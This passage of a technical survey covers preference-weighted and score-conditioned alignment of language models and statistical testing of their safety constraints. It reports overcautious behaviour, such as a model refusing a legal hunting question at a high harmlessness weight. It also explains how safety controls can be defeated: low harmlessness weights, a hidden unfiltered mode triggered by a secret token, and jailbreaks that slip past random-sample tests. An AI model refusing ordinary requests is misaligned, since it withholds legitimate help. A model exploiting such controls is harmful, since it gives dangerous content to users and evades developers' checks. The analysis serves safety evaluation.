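Leaving the harmlessness tag out is risky too. In the formula for R, an objective without a tag still counts in full, so a user who sets only helpfulness should get answers that are as harmless as possible. But the model scored 3.37 with only the helpfulness tag, below ordinary DPO. This may be because UltraFeedback, which supplied the helpfulness scores, has no safety data, so the examples that taught the model to respond to a helpfulness tag probably taught it little about harm.

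Guo and colleagues give an example in which a user wants help hiding money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty both set to 5, the model listed ways to do it. When they added a harmlessness tag at 5, it advised against breaking the law and suggested legal ways to manage money. So the tags can work together, at least in this example. Using all three may reduce helpfulness less than using the harmlessness tag alone, but the scores in the table come from one tag at a time, so they can't be used to check this.

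### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already put scores in the prompt in *SteerLM*, a project at Nvidia. They trained a model to follow seven scores from 0 to 9, including quality, humor, violence and toxicity. They first trained a second model to predict these scores and used it to label a large set of conversations. They then fine-tuned the main model on the labeled answers, good and bad. Finally, they prompted it for answers of top quality, scored them, and trained it on those too. When quality and helpfulness were set to 9 and everything else to 0, human judges preferred the larger SteerLM model to ChatGPT-3.5.

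To test the toxicity control, they took 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. An automatic detector measured the average toxicity of the model's answers:

| Requested toxicity | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066. Toxicity rose at every step, but even the maximum request raised it by only about 0.04. SteerLM learns by imitation, like the first stage of controllable preference optimization, and nothing in its training checks whether an answer has the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this weakness and introduces SteerLM 2.0 to correct it, which samples several answers from the first model and trains toward the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the requested scores. This makes the control more accurate, but if toxicity is one of the scores, it should also make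 requests for toxic answers more effective.

Dong and colleagues left hate speech and personal information out of the controls because they always want those attributes to be false. This resembles a constraint, since no user can request more of either through the controls. But they trained on all the conversations in their main dataset without filtering, so the model could still learn to imitate any hateful answers in it, which had no label to set them apart.

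### Rewards-in-Context

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) combined target scores with preference weights in *Rewards-in-Context*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on answers, with each answer's reward scores listed in its prompt to one decimal place. Few of these answers were close to the Pareto front, so they had the model generate more from prompts with ambitious target scores. They discarded any new answer that fell below a cutoff on every reward and trained again on the rest.

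The user of the finished model sets preference weights, and a formula converts them into target scores. With two objectives, the target for an objective with weight w is

- r_max, if w is at least 0.5
- r_min + 2w · (r_max − r_min), if w is less than 0.5

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores in the training data. At equal weights, the prompt requests the maximum on both objectives. If the harmlessness weight falls to 0.25, the harmlessness target drops to the middle of the range, and at zero it is r_min, the score of the most harmful answer in the data. A weight of zero is therefore an explicit request for harm.

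On helpfulness and harmlessness, the method reached a better front than rewarded soups or models trained separately for each weighting. It used about 153 hours of GPU time, compared with 623 for the soups and 1,477 for five separate models. A developer could also raise r_min in the conversion formula to a safer value without retraining, although the model might still miss the new target.

### Newer methods

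Researchers still use target scores. *Steerable by Design* (2026) includes a SteerLM-style model among its baselines. Recent papers differ mainly on whether a model should match a target score or exceed it.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, aim to hit the target score. They scale each score to lie between 0 and 1 and penalize the squared distance from the target, (score − target)². A small network predicts the final score from the model's internal state as the model writes, and the method adjusts that state at each step to bring the score closer to the target, without retraining the model. They tested qualities such as helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. Penalizing misses in both directions makes sense for verbosity, because a reader who wants a short answer is worse off with a long one.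 But an answer that is less harmful than expected doesn't leave anyone with a legitimate request worse off, unless the model became safer by refusing.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use the preference weights as target scores. Their training objective combines a weighted sum of the rewards with a penalty on the squared distance between the average rewards and the weights, which applies once that distance exceeds a tolerance. Their training settings include a harmlessness weight of zero. If the average harmlessness reward is positive in that setting, the penalty pushes it down toward zero whenever the penalty is active.

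The resulting model follows its settings closely. Its helpfulness and harmlessness results ranked in the same order as the requested weights, with a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context. He and colleagues stress that higher rewards are not always better when the goal is control. That is reasonable for humor, but it also means that users can reliably make the model's responses less harmless by requesting less harmlessness.

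In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) replace target scores with tags, because they argue that language models handle numbers too poorly to follow scores precisely. Each tag stands for a utility function, a formula that combines all the rewards into one value. Every function must rise when any reward rises, so greater safety alone never lowers an answer's value. However, the guaranteed rise is tiny. With two rewards scaled from 0 to 1, raising harmlessness from its minimum to its maximum might add as little as 0.005. The model also learns partly by imitating existing answers, each labeled with the function that suits it best, so a harmful but helpful answer can still serve as an example for some tag.

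Replacing the distance |p − c| with max(0, c − p) is a smaller change that would also stop controllable preference optimization from penalizing safer answers. An answer would then lose value only for falling short of the requested score. A harmlessness request of 1 would have no effect, making it equivalent to a safety weight of zero.

Target scores are also awkward to choose. Lee and colleagues point out that choosing them requires knowing the range of each reward in advance. A user may also request a combination of scores that no answer can achieve. Lee and colleagues' own model avoids both problems by following stated weights instead.

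### Access to the tags

All three early papers warn about misuse. Guo and colleagues write that adversarial users could steer the model toward harmful content, and conclude that developers should consider carefully whether to allow full access. Yang and colleagues say that every method of this kind has this problem, and recommend additional checks and filters. Dong and colleagues point to legitimate uses for toxic output, such as hostile characters in games and safety testing. They suggest giving most users only some of the controls and opening the rest to people with an acceptable reason.

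*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) keeps the controls secret instead. It trains one model to give a constructive answer, an unfiltered answer or a refusal, depending on which of three random strings appears in its instructions. The company's server inserts the string where the user can't see it, and can switch to refusals when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky. According to *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026), this method matched the safety of a more complex training process. But the unfiltered mode remains in the model, so anyone who learned its string and had access to edit the instructions could turn it on.

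## Training one model to follow stated weights

A weight-conditioned policy takes preference weights as input instead of target scores. Unlike mixing experts, this approach trains the model at intermediate weights, so the model should follow the weights more closely, including weights that make it unsafe.

### Training on sampled weights

Training repeats a short cycle. The training program draws preference weights at random, gives them to the model with a prompt, and scores the answer by the weighted sum of its rewards under those same weights. An update then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Over many cycles, the model learns to maximize

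average of J_w(π) over weights w drawn from p, where J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π)

Here p is the distribution the weights w are drawn from, and Jᵢ(π) is the model's average reward on objective i when it receives w. If p covers all possible weights and the network is flexible enough, the ideal result is one model that follows the best policy for any weights it receives.

The weights can enter the model as text. Lee and colleagues write them as a line of percentages, then add a description of each objective and an instruction to favor those with higher weights. MO-ODPO, a 2025 method, also uses text, and He and colleagues put a special marker before each weight. Panacea, a 2024 method, instead puts the weights into the model's parameters. According to Lee and colleagues, it adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to the network's layers. The preference weights become singular values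 of these matrices, numbers that set how strongly each part of an adapter acts.

This choice affects who can change the reward weights. A user could type them as percentages in an ordinary message, but only someone who runs the model can alter its adapters.

Text weights can also work for objectives that training left out. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives, such as humor and helpfulness, and changed only the prompt, naming another pair, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. The model produced most of a front, covering four to five times the range of an untrained model given the same prompts. Users may therefore be able to adjust harmlessness even if developers leave it off the list of adjustable objectives.

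### Low weights that work and high weights that fail

Even a perfectly trained model is unsafe at a low safety weight. On the first dangerous request from earlier, it gives the harmful answer 99.75% of the time when the safety weight is 0.2 and β is 0.1.

An imperfectly trained model can also be unsafe when the user sets a high safety weight. Lee and colleagues prove that if a model ignores the stated weights, training leads it to the best policy for the average weight. With safety weights drawn evenly between zero and one, the average is 0.5, so such a model would give the harmful answer half the time even at a safety weight of one. A model that responds to the weights only half as strongly as it should would behave at a stated safety weight of 0.8 as if the weight were 0.65. It would give the harmful answer 4.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% for the perfect model.

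How well a model learns each weight setting depends partly on how often that setting appears in training. Many methods draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α for each objective. With two objectives, small values of α put most weights near the ends of the range, and large values put most near the middle.

| Values of α | Where the weights fall | Share with a safety weight above 0.9 |
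|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | mostly near the ends | 20% |
| (1, 1) | evenly | 10% |
| (5, 5) | mostly near the middle | 0.09% |

With α at (5, 5), only about one training prompt in 1,100 has a safety weight above 0.9. Lee and colleagues compared these three distributions on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. For humor and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst of the three, and the Pareto front collapsed. But it was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness, so the model evidently learned enough from balanced weights to handle extreme ones. Training on so few extreme weights is still a risk, but this experiment doesn't establish that it makes models less harmless.

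Other researchers also found the choice of distribution important. Lee and colleagues reported that MO-ODPO worked best with α at 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. The 2024 CLP paper reported that models that read their weights from the prompt were particularly sensitive to this choice.

Maximizing the average score across sampled weight settings can make the model worse on some of them. Suppose 10% of the settings are hard for the model, and it can gain one point on each of the other 90% by losing one point on each hard setting. The average rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training favors the change. The average would still rise if the loss on each hard setting were almost nine points. If the hard settings are those with a high safety weight, the model will perform worst for users who ask for the most safety.

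Besides sampling, the training pairs can keep a model from following its weights. MO-ODPO has the model write two answers, labels the one with the higher weighted reward as the winner, and trains on the pair. If one answer is better on both objectives, it wins at every weight, and the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. When Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, the model gave similar results at every setting, even after four passes through the data. The original experiments, which used a larger model and longer training, did produce a range of trade-offs.

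He and colleagues found a related problem in a simulation where a fisherman earns separate rewards for catching fish and gathering wood. When they trained separate agents on weighted sums of the two rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, one reward dominated the results. Their method also penalizes straying from the stated weights, and a single model trained with it kept the two rewards close to the requested proportions.

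### Training on the worst-served weights

Lee and colleagues designed their method, MAESTRO, to fix uneven coverage. Instead of choosing the distribution of weights in advance, it changes the distribution during training, shifting it toward weights where the model currently scores badly. The objective is

maximize over π the minimum over α of [ average of J_w(π) over weights w drawn from Dirichlet(α) ]

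The inner minimum picks the distribution on which the model does worst, and training then raises the model's score there. Lee and colleagues call this changing distribution an adversary. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts from the current distribution, have the model answer, and score the answers.
2. Estimate how the average weighted score would change with each αᵢ, call the estimate gᵢ, and multiply αᵢ by exp(−η · gᵢ). With two objectives, the step size η is 0.1. This makes low-scoring weights more common.
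3. Draw weights for 64 more prompts from the updated distribution and train the model on its answers with PPO.

For the second step, the method compares each reward with the others in the same batch, so an objective with larger scores doesn't dominate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the update a heuristic, not an exact solution of the objective above. The method also keeps α between 0.001 and 100 so that the distribution doesn't collapse onto a single setting.

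They tested MAESTRO with LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a dataset built around potentially harmful prompts. For each pair of objectives, they ran the model at eleven settings, from a weight of zero to a weight of one in steps of a tenth. At each setting they computed the weighted score, using the same weights that the model had received. These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five training runs:

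| Method | Lowest weighted score | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.161 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 2.003 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 1.245 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.293 | 2.032 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | 2.162 |

MAESTRO's lowest score across the weight settings was higher than any other method's. Its lead was similar for humor and helpfulness, where its lowest score was 1.084, compared with 0.665 for Bone Soups, the next best method. It also had the best Pareto front for harmlessness and helpfulness on both datasets, and it kept its lead when other reward models scored the answers. Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea, so its scores may understate the original's performance.

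On a summarization task, MAESTRO's lowest score, −0.282, ranked only fourth of the five. The task's two rewards, for summary quality and faithfulness, hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues point out that the adversary can help only where it is measurably harder to score well under some weights than others.

### Why a good worst case is not a constraint

A lowest score over all settings sounds like a guarantee that covers every setting. But it is a guarantee about the weighted score. With a safety weight of w, and with H_w and S_w for the model's average helpfulness and harmlessness at that setting, MAESTRO tries to raise

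the minimum over w of [ (1 − w) · H_w + w · S_w ]

whereas a constraint requires

the minimum over w of S_w to be at least τ.

At a safety weight of zero, the weighted score is just helpfulness, so it stays the same however low harmlessness falls. A small positive weight penalizes harm only slightly. Suppose a model averages 2 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness at a safety weight of 0.2. Its weighted score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. This is higher than MAESTRO's lowest score of 0.760, so by this measure the very harmful setting would not count as the worst-served one.

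The adversary also leaves the ideal model unchanged. Lee and colleagues note that a model that is the best policy at every weight is optimal under any sampling distribution. The adversary can therefore help a model that misses its target at a high safety weight, but it does not make the target at a low safety weight any safer.

Training could instead sample more often from the weight settings that produce the least harmless responses. This would not help at a safety weight of zero, because the reward there is still helpfulness alone, and more training would only raise that reward. Methods that build a constraint into a conditioned policy have to change the reward as well as the sampling.

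Lee and colleagues found that weighted scores were far higher at the two ends of the range than near the middle, where the model has to balance conflicting objectives, so the adversary concentrated training on the middle. This suits their goal, but it leaves less training for the setting with all the weight on harmlessness, which a cautious user might choose. MAESTRO still covered as wide a range as the (5, 5) distribution, so the reduced training didn't visibly narrow its front.

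### Answers at different weights

A high harmlessness weight can make a model withhold ordinary information. MAESTRO's model answers the earlier question about which animals to hunt for fun when the weight is zero, but refuses when it is one. Hunting game animals is legal with a license in many places, so the refusal prevents little harm. The question comes from BeaverTails, even though Lee and colleagues describe that dataset's prompts as truly harmful and refusal as the correct response. A reward model that always favors refusal on such a dataset will score this refusal as a success too.

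Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, applied weights without any training. For each objective, they wrote one prompt that asks for the quality and another that asks for its opposite. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token s under both prompts, and the method combines the ratios:

probability of s ∝ w₁ · π(s | good₁) / π(s | bad₁) + … + wₖ · π(s | goodₖ) / π(s | badₖ)

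The method favors tokens that are much more likely under the good prompt than under the bad one. To avoid odd choices, it considers only tokens with more than a tenth of the top token's probability under the good prompt.

The paper prints answers to two harmful requests at three settings. One request asked how to injure someone with a tool, and the other asked for an athlete's home address.

| Harmlessness weight | Injury: helpfulness | Injury: harmlessness | Address: helpfulness | Address: harmlessness |
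|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.34 | 1.91 | 1.43 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.71 | 2.29 | −1.29 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | −1.82 | 4.05 | −4.19 |

The two requests went to different models and had different reward models, so answers can be meaningfully compared only within a request. For both requests, lowering the harmlessness weight made the answer more helpful and less harmless. At a weight of 0.9, the answer to the injury request was only a greeting, which is safe but useless. At 0.1, the model described how to cause serious harm.

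The model did worse on the request for the athlete's address. Even at a harmlessness weight of 0.9, it attempted an answer and named a state. At the lower weights it gave a street address, which may have been made up. The harmlessness prompt printed by Fu and colleagues instructs the model not to reveal celebrities' home addresses, although they may have used a different prompt for this dataset.

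Average scores confirm that a high weight may do nothing, because it can bring out only the caution that the model already has. Using only the harmlessness prompts on plain LLaMA-2-7B moved its harmlessness score on the second dataset from −0.55 to −0.56. After the model was fine-tuned on good answers, the same procedure raised the score from −0.14 to 0.52.

On the first dataset, the method also had a safeguard that didn't depend on the weights. All objectives shared one bad prompt, which asked for answers that were both unsafe and useless, so the method would favor tokens that are unlikely in an unsafe answer even with no weight on harmlessness. This safeguard was too weak to prevent the harmful answer to the injury request at a weight of 0.1.

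The same weight can also produce different behavior under different training methods. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each setting, directly from pairs of answers and without reward models. They compared their method, RACO, with a plain weighted sum of losses and with AMoPO, an earlier method. In one test, all three methods started from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and used a harmlessness weight of 0.2. The prompt came from someone planning to sabotage another person's bicycle brakes. AMoPO's model praised the plan, the weighted-sum model gave a muddled warning, and RACO's model told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the other person. Across eight comparisons at this weight, GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, gave RACO win rates of 53% to 77%.

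RACO's advantage comes from how it handles conflicts between objectives. When the plain weighted update would hurt one objective, RACO adds a correction that favors the neglected one. It then caps each objective's share of the correction at that objective's preference weight. Chen and colleagues added this cap because the uncapped correction gave too much influence to objectives the user considered unimportant.

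If the low-weight objective is safety, the cap removes some of the protection that the correction gives it. In a small worked example, Chen and colleagues gave one objective a weight of 0.05 and tracked its loss, which started at 1.41. After 100 steps, the loss had risen to 1.77 with the uncapped correction, 2.19 with the cap, and 2.87 with the plain weighted sum. If safety has a weight of zero, the cap is also zero, and safety has no effect on the update.

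A higher harmlessness weight doesn't always make a model less helpful. Chen and colleagues also tried a harmless prompt, in which a student had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended nothing had happened. At harmlessness weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the models gave nearly the same advice, to apologize and listen, and differed mainly in tone. When the prompt asked for a sexually explicit scene, both models refused, but the model at 0.5 offered a romantic scene instead. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a model with a fairly high harmlessness weight can still help with ordinary requests.

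### Weights that a network chooses

All these methods need someone to set the weights. Users may not know what balance they want, especially on a sensitive question, so some researchers train a network to choose. *Preference Orchestrator* uses a small network that reads the prompt and outputs a set of weights. Its training data are answers that people preferred. For each one, the target weight on objective k is

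wₖ = exp(rₖ/T) / ( exp(r₁/T) + … + exp(r_K/T) )

where rₖ is the answer's score on objective k, K is the number of objectives, and T is a temperature that controls how uneven the weights are. The idea is that people prefer an answer because it does well on what matters for that prompt. If the preferred answer scores high on harmlessness, the formula gives harmlessness a large weight.

A single safety weight can't suit every request, and weights that depend on the prompt address this problem. In tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, equal weights for every prompt gave a win rate of 44.2% on a benchmark of difficult prompts, and learned weights raised it to 63.5%. The four objectives in that test did not include harmlessness. In a separate test on assistant conversations, the method scored higher than Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness (0.57 against 0.34) and helpfulness (2.10 against 2.00).

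The paper also includes a theorem meant to support learned weights, but the experiments are better evidence. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far each approach falls short of the ideal, and the bound for learned weights shrinks to zero as the training data grow. However, a lower bound of zero does not limit how large the shortfall can be.

The formula doesn't reliably give dangerous prompts enough safety weight. For both of the dangerous requests from earlier, the refusal scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on safety. If people preferred the refusal both times, then with a temperature of 1 the target safety weight is about 0.73 for both. At that weight, an ideal model gives the harmful answer about 1% of the time on the first request but nearly 70% of the time on the second, where the harmful answer is more helpful. The formula uses only the preferred answer's scores, so it doesn't raise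 the safety weight when the harmful answer is more helpful.

The weights also depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model's scale. Adding one point to every helpfulness score would lower the target safety weight from 0.73 to 0.5, and the ideal model would then give the harmful answer to the first request half the time. A developer would have to calibrate the reward models against each other before relying on these weights.

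In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the weight-choosing network and the language model together. In each round, the network picks weights for a prompt, and the language model answers with those weights added to its internal state just before it chooses each token. Training keeps the highest-scoring answers and makes them more likely. It also adjusts the network to favor weights that make the kept answers easier for the language model to produce, and moves the weights it picks toward targets from the same kind of formula, this time using the scores of the model's own answers.

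This could reinforce bad behavior. If the model gives the harmful answer to the first dangerous request, that answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and at a temperature of 1 the target safety weight is only 0.27. At that weight, the ideal policy gives the harmful answer 99% of the time. Filtering out low-scoring answers may stop this reinforcement, but only if the filter gives safety enough weight.

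When a network sets the weights, it can produce an unsafe setting that no user requested. A company can remove the low end of a slider, but it would also have to apply the same limit to the network's output. In Xu and colleagues' design, the weights never appear in the prompt, so the company would need to record them separately to find out which setting produced a harmful answer.

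## Testing whether a constraint holds at every setting

Papers on adjustable models usually present their results as a plotted front. In Lee and colleagues' plot, for example, each point gives two reward models' average scores on one set of test prompts at one of 11 settings. With three objectives, they ran only 13 settings. Such plots are a reasonable way to compare methods, but a constraint must also hold for untested prompts and settings, and it concerns actual harm, which a reward model measures imperfectly.

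### Averages and individual prompts

Suppose a test set has 95 ordinary prompts and 5 dangerous ones, and a safety score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The table gives the scores at two settings.

| Setting | Each ordinary prompt | Each dangerous prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −4 | 1.7 |
| Second | 4 | −20 | 2.8 |

Both averages are above zero, although the model gives an unsafe answer to every dangerous prompt. Peng and colleagues described this "safety compensation", which can also rank settings incorrectly. The second setting would look safer on a plotted front, even though its unsafe answers are much worse. Li and colleagues also constrain only this kind of average.

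A developer can instead require at least 99% of answers to score above zero. Both settings would fail, because 5% of their answers are unsafe. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) covers statistical tests for both this kind of requirement and requirements on averages.

A failure rate is an average over prompts. If 1% of answers are harmful, the model may fail 1% of the time on every prompt, or every time on one prompt in a hundred. A tester has to sample many answers to the same prompt to tell these cases apart. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. In their example, repeated sampling found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks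 tokens, so a user who can raise it may make the model less safe without changing the preference weights.

Nazeri and colleagues also search for harmful answers directly. Their method steers the model toward harmful text, then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the harmful answers it finds. This sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so if it is above the limit, the model violates the constraint. A sum below the limit doesn't show that the model satisfies the constraint, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

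### Between the tested settings

On the first dangerous request from earlier, the log-odds of the harmful answer are (1 − 2w)/0.1, where w is the safety weight. The probability of harm is 50% at a weight of 0.5 and about 12% at 0.6, which are neighboring settings in a test of eleven. On the second request, whose harmful answer scores 3 on helpfulness, it falls from 88% at 0.7 to 12% at 0.8. The medical example showed that raising the safety weight can lower the safety score, so the harm measured at the lower of two tested settings is not guaranteed to be an upper limit for the settings between them.

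A limit on how fast harm can change would cover the untested settings. A *Lipschitz constant* K is a number such that moving the safety weight by d changes the harm rate by at most K · d. If the tested settings are h apart, every setting is within h/2 of a tested one, so

harm at any setting ≤ highest harm at a tested setting + K · h/2

For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, K follows from the earlier formula for the effect of the safety weight. Harm changes at a rate equal to a covariance divided by β, and a covariance is never larger than a quarter of the product of the two quantities' ranges. This gives

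K = (range of r_safe − r_help) / (4β)

On the first request, r_safe − r_help is −1 for the harmful answer and 1 for the refusal. The range is 2, so K is 5 when β is 0.1. With settings a tenth apart, the margin K · h/2 is 0.25. Even if harm were zero at all eleven settings, the bound would guarantee only that harm is at most 25% between them. Reducing the margin to half a percentage point takes 501 settings. For the second request, K is 10, so the same margin takes 1,001 settings. K grows with the helpfulness of the harmful answer, so no single K works for every prompt unless helpfulness scores are capped.

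A trained model may not follow the formula, so its Lipschitz constant would have to come from another source. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that such a constant exists for certain small problems. The problem must be *tabular*, meaning it has a finite number of situations and actions, a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff function must combine the scores, and every weight must be at least some positive number δ. Each setting then has exactly one best combination of average scores, which changes at a bounded rate as the weights change. They point out that a plain weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, because it can produce ties and sudden switches.

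The proof gives an explicit constant, but it can be very large. For two objectives with scores between 0 and 1, an ideal point of 1.1 on each, a smoothing parameter of 1 and a minimum weight of 0.1, the constant is about 625. Knowing the average scores everywhere to within 0.01 would then require testing more than 35,000 settings. With a minimum weight of 0.01, the constant rises to about 63,000. The true rate of change may be much lower than this worst case, but the theorem still doesn't cover a safety weight of zero, where a safety constraint is most likely to fail.

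Kubo and colleagues don't analyze neural networks theoretically. They note that earlier work on single conditioned networks typically assumes this kind of regularity without verifying it. For example, the proof in *Preference Orchestrator* assumes that the combined reward changes at a bounded rate as the weights change. This is reasonable for a weighted sum, but it doesn't show that a trained network's behavior also changes smoothly.

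*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) covers every weighting in a different sense, by proving that a small set of policies trained on a finite grid of weights includes one that is close to the best for whatever weights a user wants. The grid is finer at low weights because, with uniform steps of a tenth, a user who wants a weight of 0.05 on some objective could get a policy trained at 0.1, twice that weight.

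But "close to the best" refers to the total weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and a policy that is close by that measure can still be much less safe. On the first request, the policy trained at a safety weight of 0.5 scores 0.50 for a user who wants 0.6, and the best possible score is 0.54. Yet it gives the harmful answer 50% of the time, compared with 12% for the best policy at 0.6.

A developer can test every setting by accepting only a finite list of them. If the weights are whole percentages that sum to 100, two objectives have 101 possible settings and three have 5,151. Kim and colleagues suggest that a provider deploy only a small, fixed set of policies, which also makes it practical for people to inspect each one.

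### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model answers 200 test prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

If a model passes every prompt in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A model with a higher failure rate would pass the whole test less than one time in twenty. Establishing a failure rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which reserves half of the 5% for a lower bound and gives an upper bound of 1.8% for 200 prompts.

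With eleven settings, there are eleven chances for a bound to be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all eleven bounds at once, a developer can divide the 5% among them:

p = 1 − (0.05/11)^(1/200) ≈ 2.7%

This is called a Bonferroni correction, and it is valid even if every setting uses the same 200 prompts. Farzaneh and Simeone describe choosing settings as a procedure that tests many candidates and returns a set of them, with an error guarantee that has to apply to the whole set. One such guarantee limits the chance that the set contains any unreliable setting, and another limits the expected share of unreliable settings. The second is too weak for a non-negotiable objective, because a user can look for the unsafe settings.

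The correction isn't always necessary. Suppose the developer decides in advance to release the model only if each of the eleven settings gets through 200 prompts without a failure. If any setting has a failure rate above 1.5%, it has less than a 5% chance of passing, and so does the model. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses a related idea to keep some settings and reject others. The method uses one part of the data to order the settings on the estimated Pareto front. It then uses the other part to test them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. It can accept an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

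Requiring zero failures also rejects good models. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers has an 82% chance of answering 200 prompts without a failure. Its chance of doing so at all eleven settings is 11%, if the results are independent. Testing more prompts and allowing a few failures makes rejecting a good model less likely.

### Prompts that attackers choose

All these bounds hold only if the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a jailbreak that always works, and the model is otherwise safe. A random sample of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no jailbreak, so the model would probably pass. An attacker who knows the jailbreak would get a harmful answer every time. The 1.5% bound would still be correct for ordinary traffic, but it would not apply to the attacker's prompts.

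Developers can add known jailbreaks to the test, but the bound then applies to prompts like those, not to new kinds of jailbreak. Attackers can also send the same prompt many times. If it gets a harmful answer 1.5% of the time, 100 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one.

### Changing the grader

Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO kept its lead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. They attribute the collapse to Rewards-in-Context's training, which reproduces the scores of particular reward models and so depends more than the other methods on those models being right.

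An imperfect grader weakens the bounds on harm. If a grader catches only half of all harmful answers, finding none in 200 gives an upper bound of about 3% instead of 1.5%. If it catches one in ten, the bound is about 15%. A developer can estimate the detection rate by having people label a sample of answers, but the sample should come from the model under test. Training against a grader rewards the harmful answers it misses, so the grader may catch a smaller share of that model's harmful answers than of other models'. Farzaneh and Simeone describe methods that correct an automatic grader's bias by combining many of its grades with a smaller number of reliable labels.

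Lee and colleagues' models generated at most 128 tokens per answer, or roughly 100 words, so their scores can't include harm that would appear only later in a longer answer.

### Testing a model before accepting it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes a statistical test part of the training procedure. The method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
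2. Train the model to be helpful under a safety constraint that is deliberately stricter than the real one, so that the model is more likely to pass the final test.
3. Run the model on the held-out prompts and compute an upper bound on its average harm. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

A cost model scores harm, so lower scores are safer. The upper bound is

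average cost + t · s / √m

where m is the number of held-out prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence level. Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.2 and s is 5. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts the bound is about −0.10, so the model passes. With 400 prompts the bound is about +0.12, and the procedure rejects the same model for lack of evidence.

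The 90% means that if the procedure were repeated many times with fresh data, at most 10% of the runs would return a model whose average cost is too high. Even a model with an acceptable average cost could fail badly on some prompts. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the paper acknowledges that adversarial prompts could undermine it. The guarantee weakens if a developer keeps training new models until one passes. If ten unsafe models each have a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

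The formula relies on the average cost being approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless a few have extreme costs. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs only bounded costs, but the resulting margin is much larger. If costs range from −20 to 20, the margin for 4,000 prompts is about 0.68 instead of 0.10, and the model in the example would fail.

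The experiments support the method, but not strongly. In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, every trained model passed the safety test and met the limit on a larger held-out dataset. Thirty successes give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the procedure's failure rate, just under the promised 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so they are less informative than 30 independent ones. And because no trial produced an unsafe model, the experiments didn't test whether the procedure would reject one.

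A comparison of HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF used a 3-billion-parameter model and 4,000 held-out prompts. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on average cost, but only HC-RLHF met the stricter limits of −9 and −12. Each method was run only once at each limit. HC-RLHF's extra caution didn't make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times, with 15 ties.

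The cost limit is a weak point in HC-RLHF's test. Unlike Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between answers, so the cost scale has no meaningful zero. A model can therefore pass the test at a limit of zero without most of its answers being safe.

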